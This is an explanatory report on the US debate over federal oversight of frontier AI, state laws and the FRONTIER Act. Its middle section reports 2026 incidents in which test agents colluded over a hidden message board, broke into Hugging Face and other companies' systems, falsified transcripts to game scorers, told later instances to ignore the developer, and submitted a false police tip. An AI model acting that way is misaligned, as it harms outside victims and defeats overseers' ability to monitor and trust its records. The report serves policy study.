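# The US Debate over Federal Oversight of Advanced AI and the Race with China

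## Background: federal AI policy before the summer of 2026

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. The companies that build the most capable systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, largely decide for themselves what to test and when to release their systems. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Members of both parties in Congress then proposed giving federal regulators power over such developers. President Donald Trump and many Republicans prefer voluntary commitments and argue that binding rules would make the country lose its lead over China. By early December 2026, no frontier AI bill had become law.

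### Models, agents and the tools of oversight

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers often use the amount of computing power used in training as a stand-in. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic), counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The legislature evidently expected these definitions to become outdated, because it requires a state department to review them every year from 2027.

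An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools and little human direction. A chatbot asked about flights returns text, while an agent may open the airline's site, choose a seat and pay. These intermediate steps make agents harder to test. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher quoted in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), points out that a tester who checks only whether the agent booked the right flight will miss a serious mistake made along the way.

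Federal oversight could take several forms, and the bills of 2026 differ mostly in which ones they include. The lightest is disclosure, in which a developer publishes how it looks for dangers and what it found. Incident reporting also requires the developer to notify an agency within a fixed time after something goes wrong. In an audit, an outsider checks whether the company kept to its own safety rules. In pre-deployment evaluation, testers instead examine the model itself for dangerous abilities or behaviour before the company releases it or uses it internally.

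A developer could do all of this and still release whatever it liked. Under licensing, a developer cannot release a model until a regulator approves it. With a shutdown order, an agency tells a developer to switch off or restrict a system that is already running. Under liability, people harmed by an AI system can sue, and the prospect of paying damages is supposed to make companies careful in advance.

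The categories overlap in practice. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a House bill of November 2026 that would give the National Security Agency 30 days, extendable by another 30, to examine a powerful model. The bill is formally a testing rule, but it comes close to a licence because developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, unless the government missed its deadline.

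### CAISI, a testing body without powers

The federal body closest to this work is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, took "safety" out of the name, and the department promised in its announcement that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." In the autumn of 2026, after Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", it officially became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The bills to make it permanent were drafted under its previous name.

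The center's work has changed less than its name. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of what their systems could contribute to cyberattacks or to biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign AI systems.

CAISI lacks authority. Congress has never passed a law establishing it, so an administration can reshape it at will, and developers can decline to hand over a model without breaking any rule. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally obliged to listen to its findings. (Transformer is an AI policy publication whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, also pays for a good deal of AI safety work.) CAISI had apparently tested at least one of two Anthropic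 models only days before the Commerce Department restricted them in June 2026, but its results seem to have had little influence on the decision.

CAISI is also short of money. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, plus a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years. According to Transformer, its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff.

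In April 2026 the White House removed the center's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since then. In June, according to the Hindustan Times article *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. The halt does not seem to have been total, since NIST's site lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out on 16 June. Former officials told the Associated Press that by November the White House had asked the center's leaders to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that politics or the industry will now distort the center's findings. Others think that being closer to the president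 could bring the center more attention and perhaps a bigger budget.

Members of both parties support putting CAISI into law. The House science committee unanimously approved a bill to do so, H.R. 9363, in June 2026. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, the bill provides $20 million a year, but its sponsor, California Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million. Putting CAISI into law would make it harder to abolish, but the bill keeps agreements with developers voluntary (House Science Committee, 2026), so companies could still refuse to give it a model.

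### The states move first

While Congress debated, three large states passed laws on frontier models. California's came first. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable chance that a model will materially contribute, in one incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack carried out without meaningful human supervision, or the model's escape from its developer's control. Developers must also publish a report on each new model and regularly send the state's emergency office summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law also protects whistleblowers.

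New York's RAISE Act began as a tougher bill, but its final version dropped independent audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. An amendment then matched the company-size threshold to California's and cut the largest fines from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, by contrast, requires a large developer to hire an outside auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, the fee may not depend on the result, and the developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days.

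| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, later amended | July 2026 |
| Main duties apply from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Deadline to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

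The definition of an incident matters more than the deadlines. In California and Illinois, a loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but only on the scale described above. Otherwise, the model must have deceived its own developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. An agent that broke into another company's servers and hurt nobody might never trigger a report.

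Even so, the state laws have effects far beyond the three states, because the same few companies sell everywhere. State lawmakers cited by Dougherty (2026) estimate that those states make up about 40% of the US AI market.

### Preemption

Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it. This is called preemption, and Congress can decide how far it goes. A federal "floor" displaces only weaker state rules, while full preemption also displaces stricter ones. If Congress blocks state rules without writing federal ones, developers are subject to neither, which is why preemption is so bitterly disputed.

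The state laws were written to accommodate federal rules. California's law does not apply where federal law preempts it, and California and Illinois each let a company meet the state's incident-reporting requirements by complying with an equivalent federal standard. Illinois accepts a federal standard only if it also requires independent audits.

Opponents of state AI regulation tried three times in 2025 to block it. In May the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of a large budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. In the autumn Republican leaders tried to put preemption into the annual defence bill, and gave up in early December. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order that, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), directs federal agencies to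 challenge state laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order cannot override state law without a court ruling or an act of Congress, and California's law came into force three weeks later. In June 2026 a bipartisan House draft proposed preempting state laws on the development of frontier models for three years.

### How a bill becomes law, and where it gets stuck

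That House text was a discussion draft, which sponsors publish for comment before formally introducing a bill. Once introduced, a bill gets a number and goes to one or more committees, and most bills go no further. If a committee proceeds, it holds a markup, a meeting at which members amend the text and vote on it. The full chamber may then take it up on the floor. The House and Senate must pass identical text before the president can sign it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

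Every unfinished bill lapses when a Congress ends, and the present one ends on 3 January 2027. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* reports that a bill to put CAISI into law cleared a Senate committee in 2024, went no further, and had to be reintroduced in February 2026.

Most Senate bills need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate before a simple majority can pass them. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterm elections, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them 56 Senate seats from January. Even if united, Democrats would need four Republican votes to end debate on an AI bill and eleven to override a veto. Budget bills can avoid the 60-vote rule, which helps explain why the 2025 moratorium first appeared in one.

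Congress has passed the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly bill that sets military policy, every year for more than six decades, so lawmakers also try to attach measures to it that would struggle alone. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version for fiscal 2027. At the start of December, members of both parties were trying to add limits on chip sales to China to the final text. The version the House committee approved in June included an AI incident-reporting programme, but only for the Defense Department's own systems.

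### The two positions

Supporters of binding rules argue that a frontier developer's mistakes can injure people who never agreed to the risk, and that competition rewards the company that spends the least time checking. They consider voluntary promises unreliable because a company can restrict an outside evaluator's access or stop using one. The California Legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public, and concluded that reporting had to be mandatory. Josh Gottheimer, the New Jersey Democrat behind the House testing bill, argues that private testers cannot fill the gap because they lack the capacity and the security clearances. Supporters conclude that the government has to examine the models itself, and that it can count on access only if the law requires it. They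 note that Americans accept federal crash standards for cars and that carmakers still compete, and they argue that being first does not help a country that cannot control what it has built.

Opponents of federal oversight argue that AI will shape military power, science and the economy, and that if China takes the lead, the most powerful systems will belong to a rival government that American law doesn't bind. Rules written in Washington, they say, slow only the developers who obey them. New models arrive every few months, so a review lasting one or two months can use up much of a narrow lead. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, has warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment no matter who runs it. The government also struggles to hire people who can judge a frontier model, because industry pays them far more. In the opponents' view, a statute would lock in today's guesses, while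 a voluntary agreement can change as fast as the technology does, and companies already have commercial reasons to keep their products under control. They say state laws add to the burden. In a statement carried by MeriTalk, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said that America should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China" through fifty different sets of rules.

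## The agent incidents of 2026

The case that started the argument in Congress began as a safety test. In early July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its newest models could attack software, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. In each exercise, an agent has to exploit a known weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". Companies run such tests to learn what safeguards a model will need, so they switch off some of the protections in the versions customers use. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once. Each was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no internet access.

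### The break-in at Hugging Face

ExploitGym's creators estimate that roughly 30 to 40% of its exercises are impossible, because the weakness the agent must use doesn't lead to the flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. The agents rarely gave up on these tasks and instead looked for ways to cheat.

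On 8 July a stuck agent found that it could leave notes for other agents in an internal system that supplied software to all of them. It asked for help, and others answered. Within three hours about 50 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, carried out the review with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

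The agents soon worked out the correct flags without solving the exercises, and could have submitted them for full marks. But some had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would also check how each agent had got its flag. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

The agents became fairly well organised. One sent hundreds of assignments to others, who passed parts of the work on. Some acted as recruiters and persuaded agents whose time was nearly up to run experiments that could ruin those agents' own results. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work, as agents hoped that records of other test runs stored there would reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July one agent found Hugging Face login credentials that people had left exposed on the internet, and the next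 day agents got into the company's servers. About 700 took part, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been on the message board for some hours when the attack began.

Many of the agents recognised that they were departing from their task. OpenAI describes one that paused after noting in its reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one continued. A minority refused, including one that called what it saw on the board "clearly unethical" and wrote "We won't."

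Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the site's public models. OpenAI's later account adds that the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers and gained full control of one, and that some of them copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. It also reports that the agents took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base.

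OpenAI's defences did little to end the attack. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment, and the reviewers could not find out why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the attack three days later. OpenAI did not notice until its first alert on 19 July, about a week after the agents had entered Hugging Face's servers. By then the agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator control of a research cluster. Staff connected the two intrusions on 20 July, told Hugging Face, and disclosed OpenAI's part the next day.

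The warning signs went back to May, when agents in training began leaving one another messages. Late that month an OpenAI team saw one agent using a message board and others reaching the internet. On 4 July heavy agent traffic crashed the internal software system. The security team closed a hole and rebuilt the system, which happened to wipe the messages, and the company resumed its tests. The people in charge of the repair did not know what the messages meant. OpenAI had software that monitors models' written reasoning for misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the software would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

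### What the outside reviewers could check

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research did the independent review. They worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They were not paid, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI gave them a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, the records of what each agent did and how it reasoned. To check how much of the board's activity the transcripts covered, the reviewers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity.

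Nobody could read all this in six days, since a single transcript often ran to millions of words or word fragments. The reviewers gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had already released. This was awkward because METR attributes about 5% of the agents in the attack to the same model, and the other 95% to an unreleased research model that the reviewers could not question. The analysing agents made mistakes and sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing, and the reviewers could not rule out that the agents had misled them. The review's percentages are therefore estimates. The sequence of events is more certain because it fits Hugging Face's own observations.

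Some of the transcripts were unreliable in places. A transcript lists each tool call, which is a command the agent gives to a computer, and its result. Some agents found ways to falsify this record. The reviewers found clear signs of falsification in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined. All the cases they found were small, obvious trials, and whenever an agent explained itself, the aim was to fool the automated scorer, never a human. The reviewers could not rule out subtler falsification. The falsified records are probably the finding that matters most for regulation, because any auditor or federal investigator would depend on the same kind of record.

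OpenAI also set the limits of the review. The parties agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and why. They left out whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, whether it responded well, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own network. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, and allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. The reviewers wrote that, except where they noted otherwise, the cuts removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their access depended on OpenAI's permission, and they admitted that concern about a harsh report discouraging companies from inviting outsiders again affected judgement calls in the drafting. They stand by their findings.

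### The break-ins at Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs of its Claude models. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that the review had found three break-ins. All three happened in test environments supplied by an outside firm, Irregular. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) noted that Claude, unlike OpenAI's agents, did not need a previously unknown software flaw to get online.

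Anthropic considers the first case the most harmful. Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company, found a real one with the same name, took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. It did so in four runs. In the second case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public registry from which most Python programmers install software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used the credentials it captured there to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application, then stopped when it realised the company was real. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before it published, and neither had noticed anything.

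Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which is whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to Anthropic, Claude had sincerely believed that the real internet was part of the exercise. Some observers found this persuasive. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says, "The environment lied to the model by accident, and the model believed it."

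By September Anthropic no longer held that view. Its researchers had re-run Mythos 5 from various points in its transcript while making it clearer that the targets were real. The model kept attacking, even as it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same computer outputs without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise a real system. The company concluded that Claude had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and had been reckless about the consequences. It conceded that it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. Opus 4.7 did somewhat better. It recognised that its target was real and treated it as one it was allowed to attack, but it attacked much less often when the researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the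 attack.

The same assessment disclosed a fourth break-in, from January 2026, which the July search had missed. It also reported that Opus 4.7 had deleted records at the company it attacked, which the July account had not mentioned. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) states that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

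On 5 August, Meta said that one of its models, Muse Spark 1.1, had hacked another organisation during a cybersecurity test after an error by Irregular gave it internet access. The model exploited a vulnerability in a third-party service, according to Meta's statement in The News. Meta did not name the victim.

Anthropic's next report, on 9 October, described conduct that was less dramatic and closer to what ordinary users ask of agents. Claude had filled in and submitted real web forms and worked around restrictions on websites, some of them belonging to government agencies. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reported that Anthropic calls most of these cases "persistence", meaning that Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was practising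 tasks on randomly chosen web pages and came to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. It submitted a tip that began "I may have information regarding this case." Its instructions ruled out logging in, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but not sending forms.

The tip did little damage, because the police system marked it as spam and no detective saw it. The police department objected more to the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip, which it called "unacceptable" in a statement quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

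### Late detection and selective disclosure

OpenAI published six more cases in September. Two of them appear below, with dates from the Romanian outlet Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*. Together with the others, they show how long developers took to find out what their systems had done.

| Incident in 2026 | Took place | Developer noticed | Public learned of developer's role |
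|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: fourth break-in | January | August | 9 September |
| Anthropic: first three break-ins | from April | 24 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI: model uses other people's exposed access keys to look for revenue data | 15 May | 25 May | September |
| OpenAI: agents enter Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July | 21 July |
| OpenAI: model writes notes telling its next instance to ignore the developer | 18 July | 9 August | September |
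| Anthropic: false police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 9 October |

The delays in the table range from about a week to about seven months. To their credit, the companies usually told the public within days or weeks of learning of an incident, but they chose what to disclose. In its first post, OpenAI (2026) promised a technical report in the coming weeks. By 29 July, the fullest account was a 23-page report from Hugging Face, while OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its post, as Fortune (2026) noted. Anthropic did not name the organisations its models had attacked and planned to release only one transcript at first. OpenAI warned that its six September cases were individual examples and did not measure how often such behaviour occurs.

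Nobody outside the companies knows that frequency. Anews' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026) relays Axios's reporting that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were reviewing tens of thousands of episodes in which models had taken steps an outside evaluator would find problematic, and that many of these had yet to become public. The count includes failed attempts and tests in which researchers deliberately provoked misbehaviour, and most of the episodes are not known to have caused any harm. The law required little of this to be disclosed. Of the three state laws, only California's was in force that July, and its reporting rule probably did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, which hurt nobody and happened during a test.

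### Intent and ordinary use

None of the published evidence suggests that a model set out to hurt people. OpenAI's agents were trying to get a better test score. In its four cases, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempts to hide. These findings count against the more frightening interpretations of the summer's incidents, though they are limited comfort to the companies whose servers the agents entered.

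All the confirmed break-ins at outside companies happened during cybersecurity tests in which models were assigned to attack something and the usual safeguards were off. OpenAI later measured how often its model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and the rate fell more than a hundredfold once the company added the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. This is good evidence that customers are unlikely to see anything like the July attack.

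Lesser misconduct has also occurred outside tests. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the October cases arose in Anthropic's internal use of Claude as well as in evaluations, and the Axios story's sources described some episodes in real-world applications. Companies also rely on unreleased models for more and more of their daily work, and rules that apply only at release would not cover incidents involving those models. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reports that, a day before the Hugging Face announcement, OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model had ignored an instruction to keep its test results private and posted them on a public site. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher quoted there, compares such incidents to a new aircraft crashing during a test flight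 onto people who were never passengers.

### The case for existing law and company fixes

Some people draw a calmer conclusion, and their argument is reasonable. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act already makes intentional unauthorised access to computers a crime and in many cases lets victims sue for their losses. The causes were mundane, such as a connection left open and monitoring that nobody had switched on, and the companies moved quickly to fix them. OpenAI paused part of its training, held back its largest planned run, and now requires monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or tests. Staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Anthropic stopped its cyber tests on the day it found signs of trouble. It now blocks attempts to leave a test environment as they happen and asks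 outside testers to verify that a sandbox is sealed before every evaluation.

The newer models also behave better. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for its two successors. The disclosures began with one company's voluntary admission, which led a competitor to search its own files within two days. A regulator with heavy penalties might have made companies more cautious about disclosing incidents.

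This argument is weakest on criminal law. The statute punishes intentional access, and no employee of OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta appears to have intended any. An AI agent can't stand trial, so a prosecutor would have to show that a person had the required intent, and carelessness about a sandbox probably doesn't qualify. Civil suits look more promising, but victims can't sue until they know about the break-in, and two of Anthropic's victims learned of theirs from Anthropic.

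The fixes are harder to judge from outside. They address July's failures, but a 30% rate in simulation is still high. One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. The companies tested the fixes themselves, and under current law no federal body can require them to prove the fixes work.

### The political response

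Members of Congress first responded with letters. On 7 August, two days after Meta's disclosure, the Delaware Democrat Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how Meta contained its models, how it detected anomalies and who had approved testing with reduced safeguards. On 15 September ten House members from both parties signed a joint letter that cited bills on frontier developers and rogue agents. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who also wants to make AI companies liable for harm, opened an investigation.

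The incidents also became a diplomatic matter later in September, when the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, demanded that OpenAI explain several breaches by its agents, including a hack of Australian government sites. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also meddled with US government websites. Anthropic briefed the White House on the October cases that involved American agencies. Trump responded by having the companies promise to police themselves, in an agreement he called "morally binding".

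The courts may settle some questions before Congress does. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and a company spokesperson called the suit "completely without merit". California brought its own case on 16 November. The state alleges, according to the Los Angeles Times, that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Foreseeability helps a plaintiff because courts can hold a company responsible for harm it should have anticipated, even if nobody meant to cause it. OpenAI acknowledged in its own report that a team inside the company had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, and this is likely to be part of the argument.

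## The FRONTIER Act

The House already had a detailed proposal when the Hugging Face break-in became public. On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, the sponsor of the CAISI bill, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. On 23 July they introduced its safety provisions as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). By late November Trahan was rewriting that bill without Obernolte's agreement.

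Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would sign a bill that preempted state AI laws, according to the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank. Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced the hacking capabilities of its Mythos model. The summer's incidents came too late to shape much of the text. The printed bill is dated 22 July, one day after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in.

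### What changed between June and July

Only the first of the draft's four titles dealt with frontier models. The other three covered the workforce, cybersecurity, and research and international cooperation. The July bill is 74 pages long and stricter in most respects. Both versions use California's definition of a frontier model, which is a model trained using more than 10^26 operations.

| | June draft | July bill |
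|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with over $500 million in revenue the previous year | "Large" developers: over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. "Very large" ones: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion |
| Regulator | CAISI, with $100 million a year for three years | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, with no funding except registration fees |
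| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes, and it must meet federal minimum requirements |
| Audits | Twice a year, by a licensed private verifier | Yearly by an independent auditor. Very large developers also need a licensed verifier, which reports at least twice a year |
| Deadline to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation per day | The same, but $10 million for defying a suspension order |
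| Power to suspend a model | None. Verifiers refer urgent dangers to the Attorney General | Commerce Secretary |
| State laws | No state laws on model development for three years | No state rules on three subjects, with no end date |

In the Office of Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the bill, argues that the spending test limits the rules to a few companies and spares startups. But a developer counts as large only if it passes both tests. A laboratory that had spent $20 billion on one very large model and sold almost nothing would only have to report incidents to the government and, if it released the model, publish a report. The Under Secretary may raise the thresholds but not lower them, even though better methods let developers build an equally capable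 model with less computing power each year.

The new regulator is the bill's weakest part, though a committee could easily fix it. The June draft would have written CAISI into law for three years, with ten times its current budget. The July bill doesn't mention CAISI and instead makes the Under Secretary responsible for writing rules, handling incident reports and licensing verifiers. The only basis for that office in the bill is a single line in the definitions, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write three sets of rules, and the bill provides no staff to do it.

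The bill shortens the deadline for reporting incidents, but it also covers fewer of them. The June list included any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures", which might have covered every user who tricked a chatbot past its filters. The July list has four items:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, or alters or steals them;
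- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm;
- the developer loses control of the model;
- the model deceives its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows greater catastrophic risk.

Unlike the California and Illinois laws, the federal bill requires companies to report a loss of control even if nobody is hurt, and it has no exemption for tests, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in. It is less clear whether Anthropic's cases would count, because Claude was attacking what its instructions had told it to attack. The bill never defines "loss of control", and it is unclear whether the Under Secretary could define it by rule.

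The 72-hour deadline would not have made OpenAI notice the attack sooner, because it runs from when a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. OpenAI received its first alert on 19 July and went public on 21 July, within the limit. Lawyers would instead argue about whether the warning signs in late May had already started the 72 hours.

The public would learn little from these reports, although Erin Houchin, the Indiana Republican who co-sponsored both versions, said the OpenAI incident was the kind that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors." Developers would submit them confidentially to the Commerce Department. State attorneys general who sign up could see them, and from 2028 Congress and the president would receive anonymised totals once a year.

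The June draft barred employers from punishing people who reported violations of federal AI law. A worker could complain to the Labor Department, go to court if the department took more than 180 days, and win back the job with double the lost pay. The July bill drops this section, which matters because employees are often the first to see a problem. The sponsors may have dropped it because it would have involved yet another committee. California's whistleblower protections would probably survive, since the July bill's preemption clause covers other subjects.

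### One company under the July bill

A hypothetical developer that has earned $8 billion and spent $15 billion on AI over the past three years would be a very large frontier developer, with the duties of all three tiers.

To train a model, Calder must have a current disclosure statement on file with the Under Secretary, listing its offices, its main owners and three contacts. The penalty for training without one is $10,000 a day. Calder doesn't need permission to start training, because the bill gives the Under Secretary no power to reject a complete statement.

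Calder must also publish a safety framework that sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous, how the company tests for them, and how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally. Calder writes the framework itself, subject to the federal minimum, but then has to follow it. Violations can cost Calder $1 million a day, and an outside auditor checks compliance every year.

Suppose Calder first uses the new model for its own research. Every three months it sends the Commerce Department a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use. The licensed verifier it hired also reviews these risks and sends each report to Calder and the Under Secretary at the same time. Calder has 14 days to tell the verifier what it will fix, and the verifier then has seven days to judge whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, Calder publishes a version with trade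 secrets and security details removed.

Calder can release the model even if the verifier concludes that the safeguards are inadequate. The bill penalises a developer for obstructing the verifier, skipping a step or misleading the government, but not for having inadequate safeguards. The Under Secretary's rules may require corrective action in some circumstances, but the bill does not specify which. Calder has to publish a report on the model's intended uses and risk assessments by the day of release. Unlike the bills that rely on government-run testing, this one does not require a federal agency to test the model before release.

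Six weeks later, Calder's engineers find that agents running on the model have broken into the control systems of a regional power grid and no longer respond to commands. People could die, so Calder must alert law enforcement within 24 hours. It must also report to the Under Secretary within 72 hours. The Under Secretary can order an immediate extra assessment. If the verifier decides the model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must refer the case to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

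The Secretary can then issue a provisional order that halts or restricts the model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary must normally warn Calder first and give it a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this step if the danger is too imminent. The order takes effect as soon as Calder receives it. It also covers modified copies of the model and any later model trained largely on its outputs.

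Calder has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The provisional order lapses after at most 45 days. If both sides use all their time, the Secretary has 5 days left to issue a final order, which requires a written finding. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding. Defying either kind of order can cost $10 million a day, and anyone who does so wilfully faces up to 10 years in prison.

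Calder can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, but it can challenge the provisional order only by arguing that the law is unconstitutional. A judge might never review a provisional order that lapses without a final one. This gives a lot of power to one political appointee, who has to consult the Under Secretary but can ignore the advice.

The Secretary can act only on a catastrophic risk, which the bill defines using the same casualty and damage thresholds as California's law. The July break-in at Hugging Face probably would not have met this test. But the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a risk can be present long before any disaster is near. Read literally, this definition would let the Secretary suspend a model over a disaster that is years away. A court would probably give "imminent" its ordinary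 meaning, but Congress could settle the question by writing a better definition.

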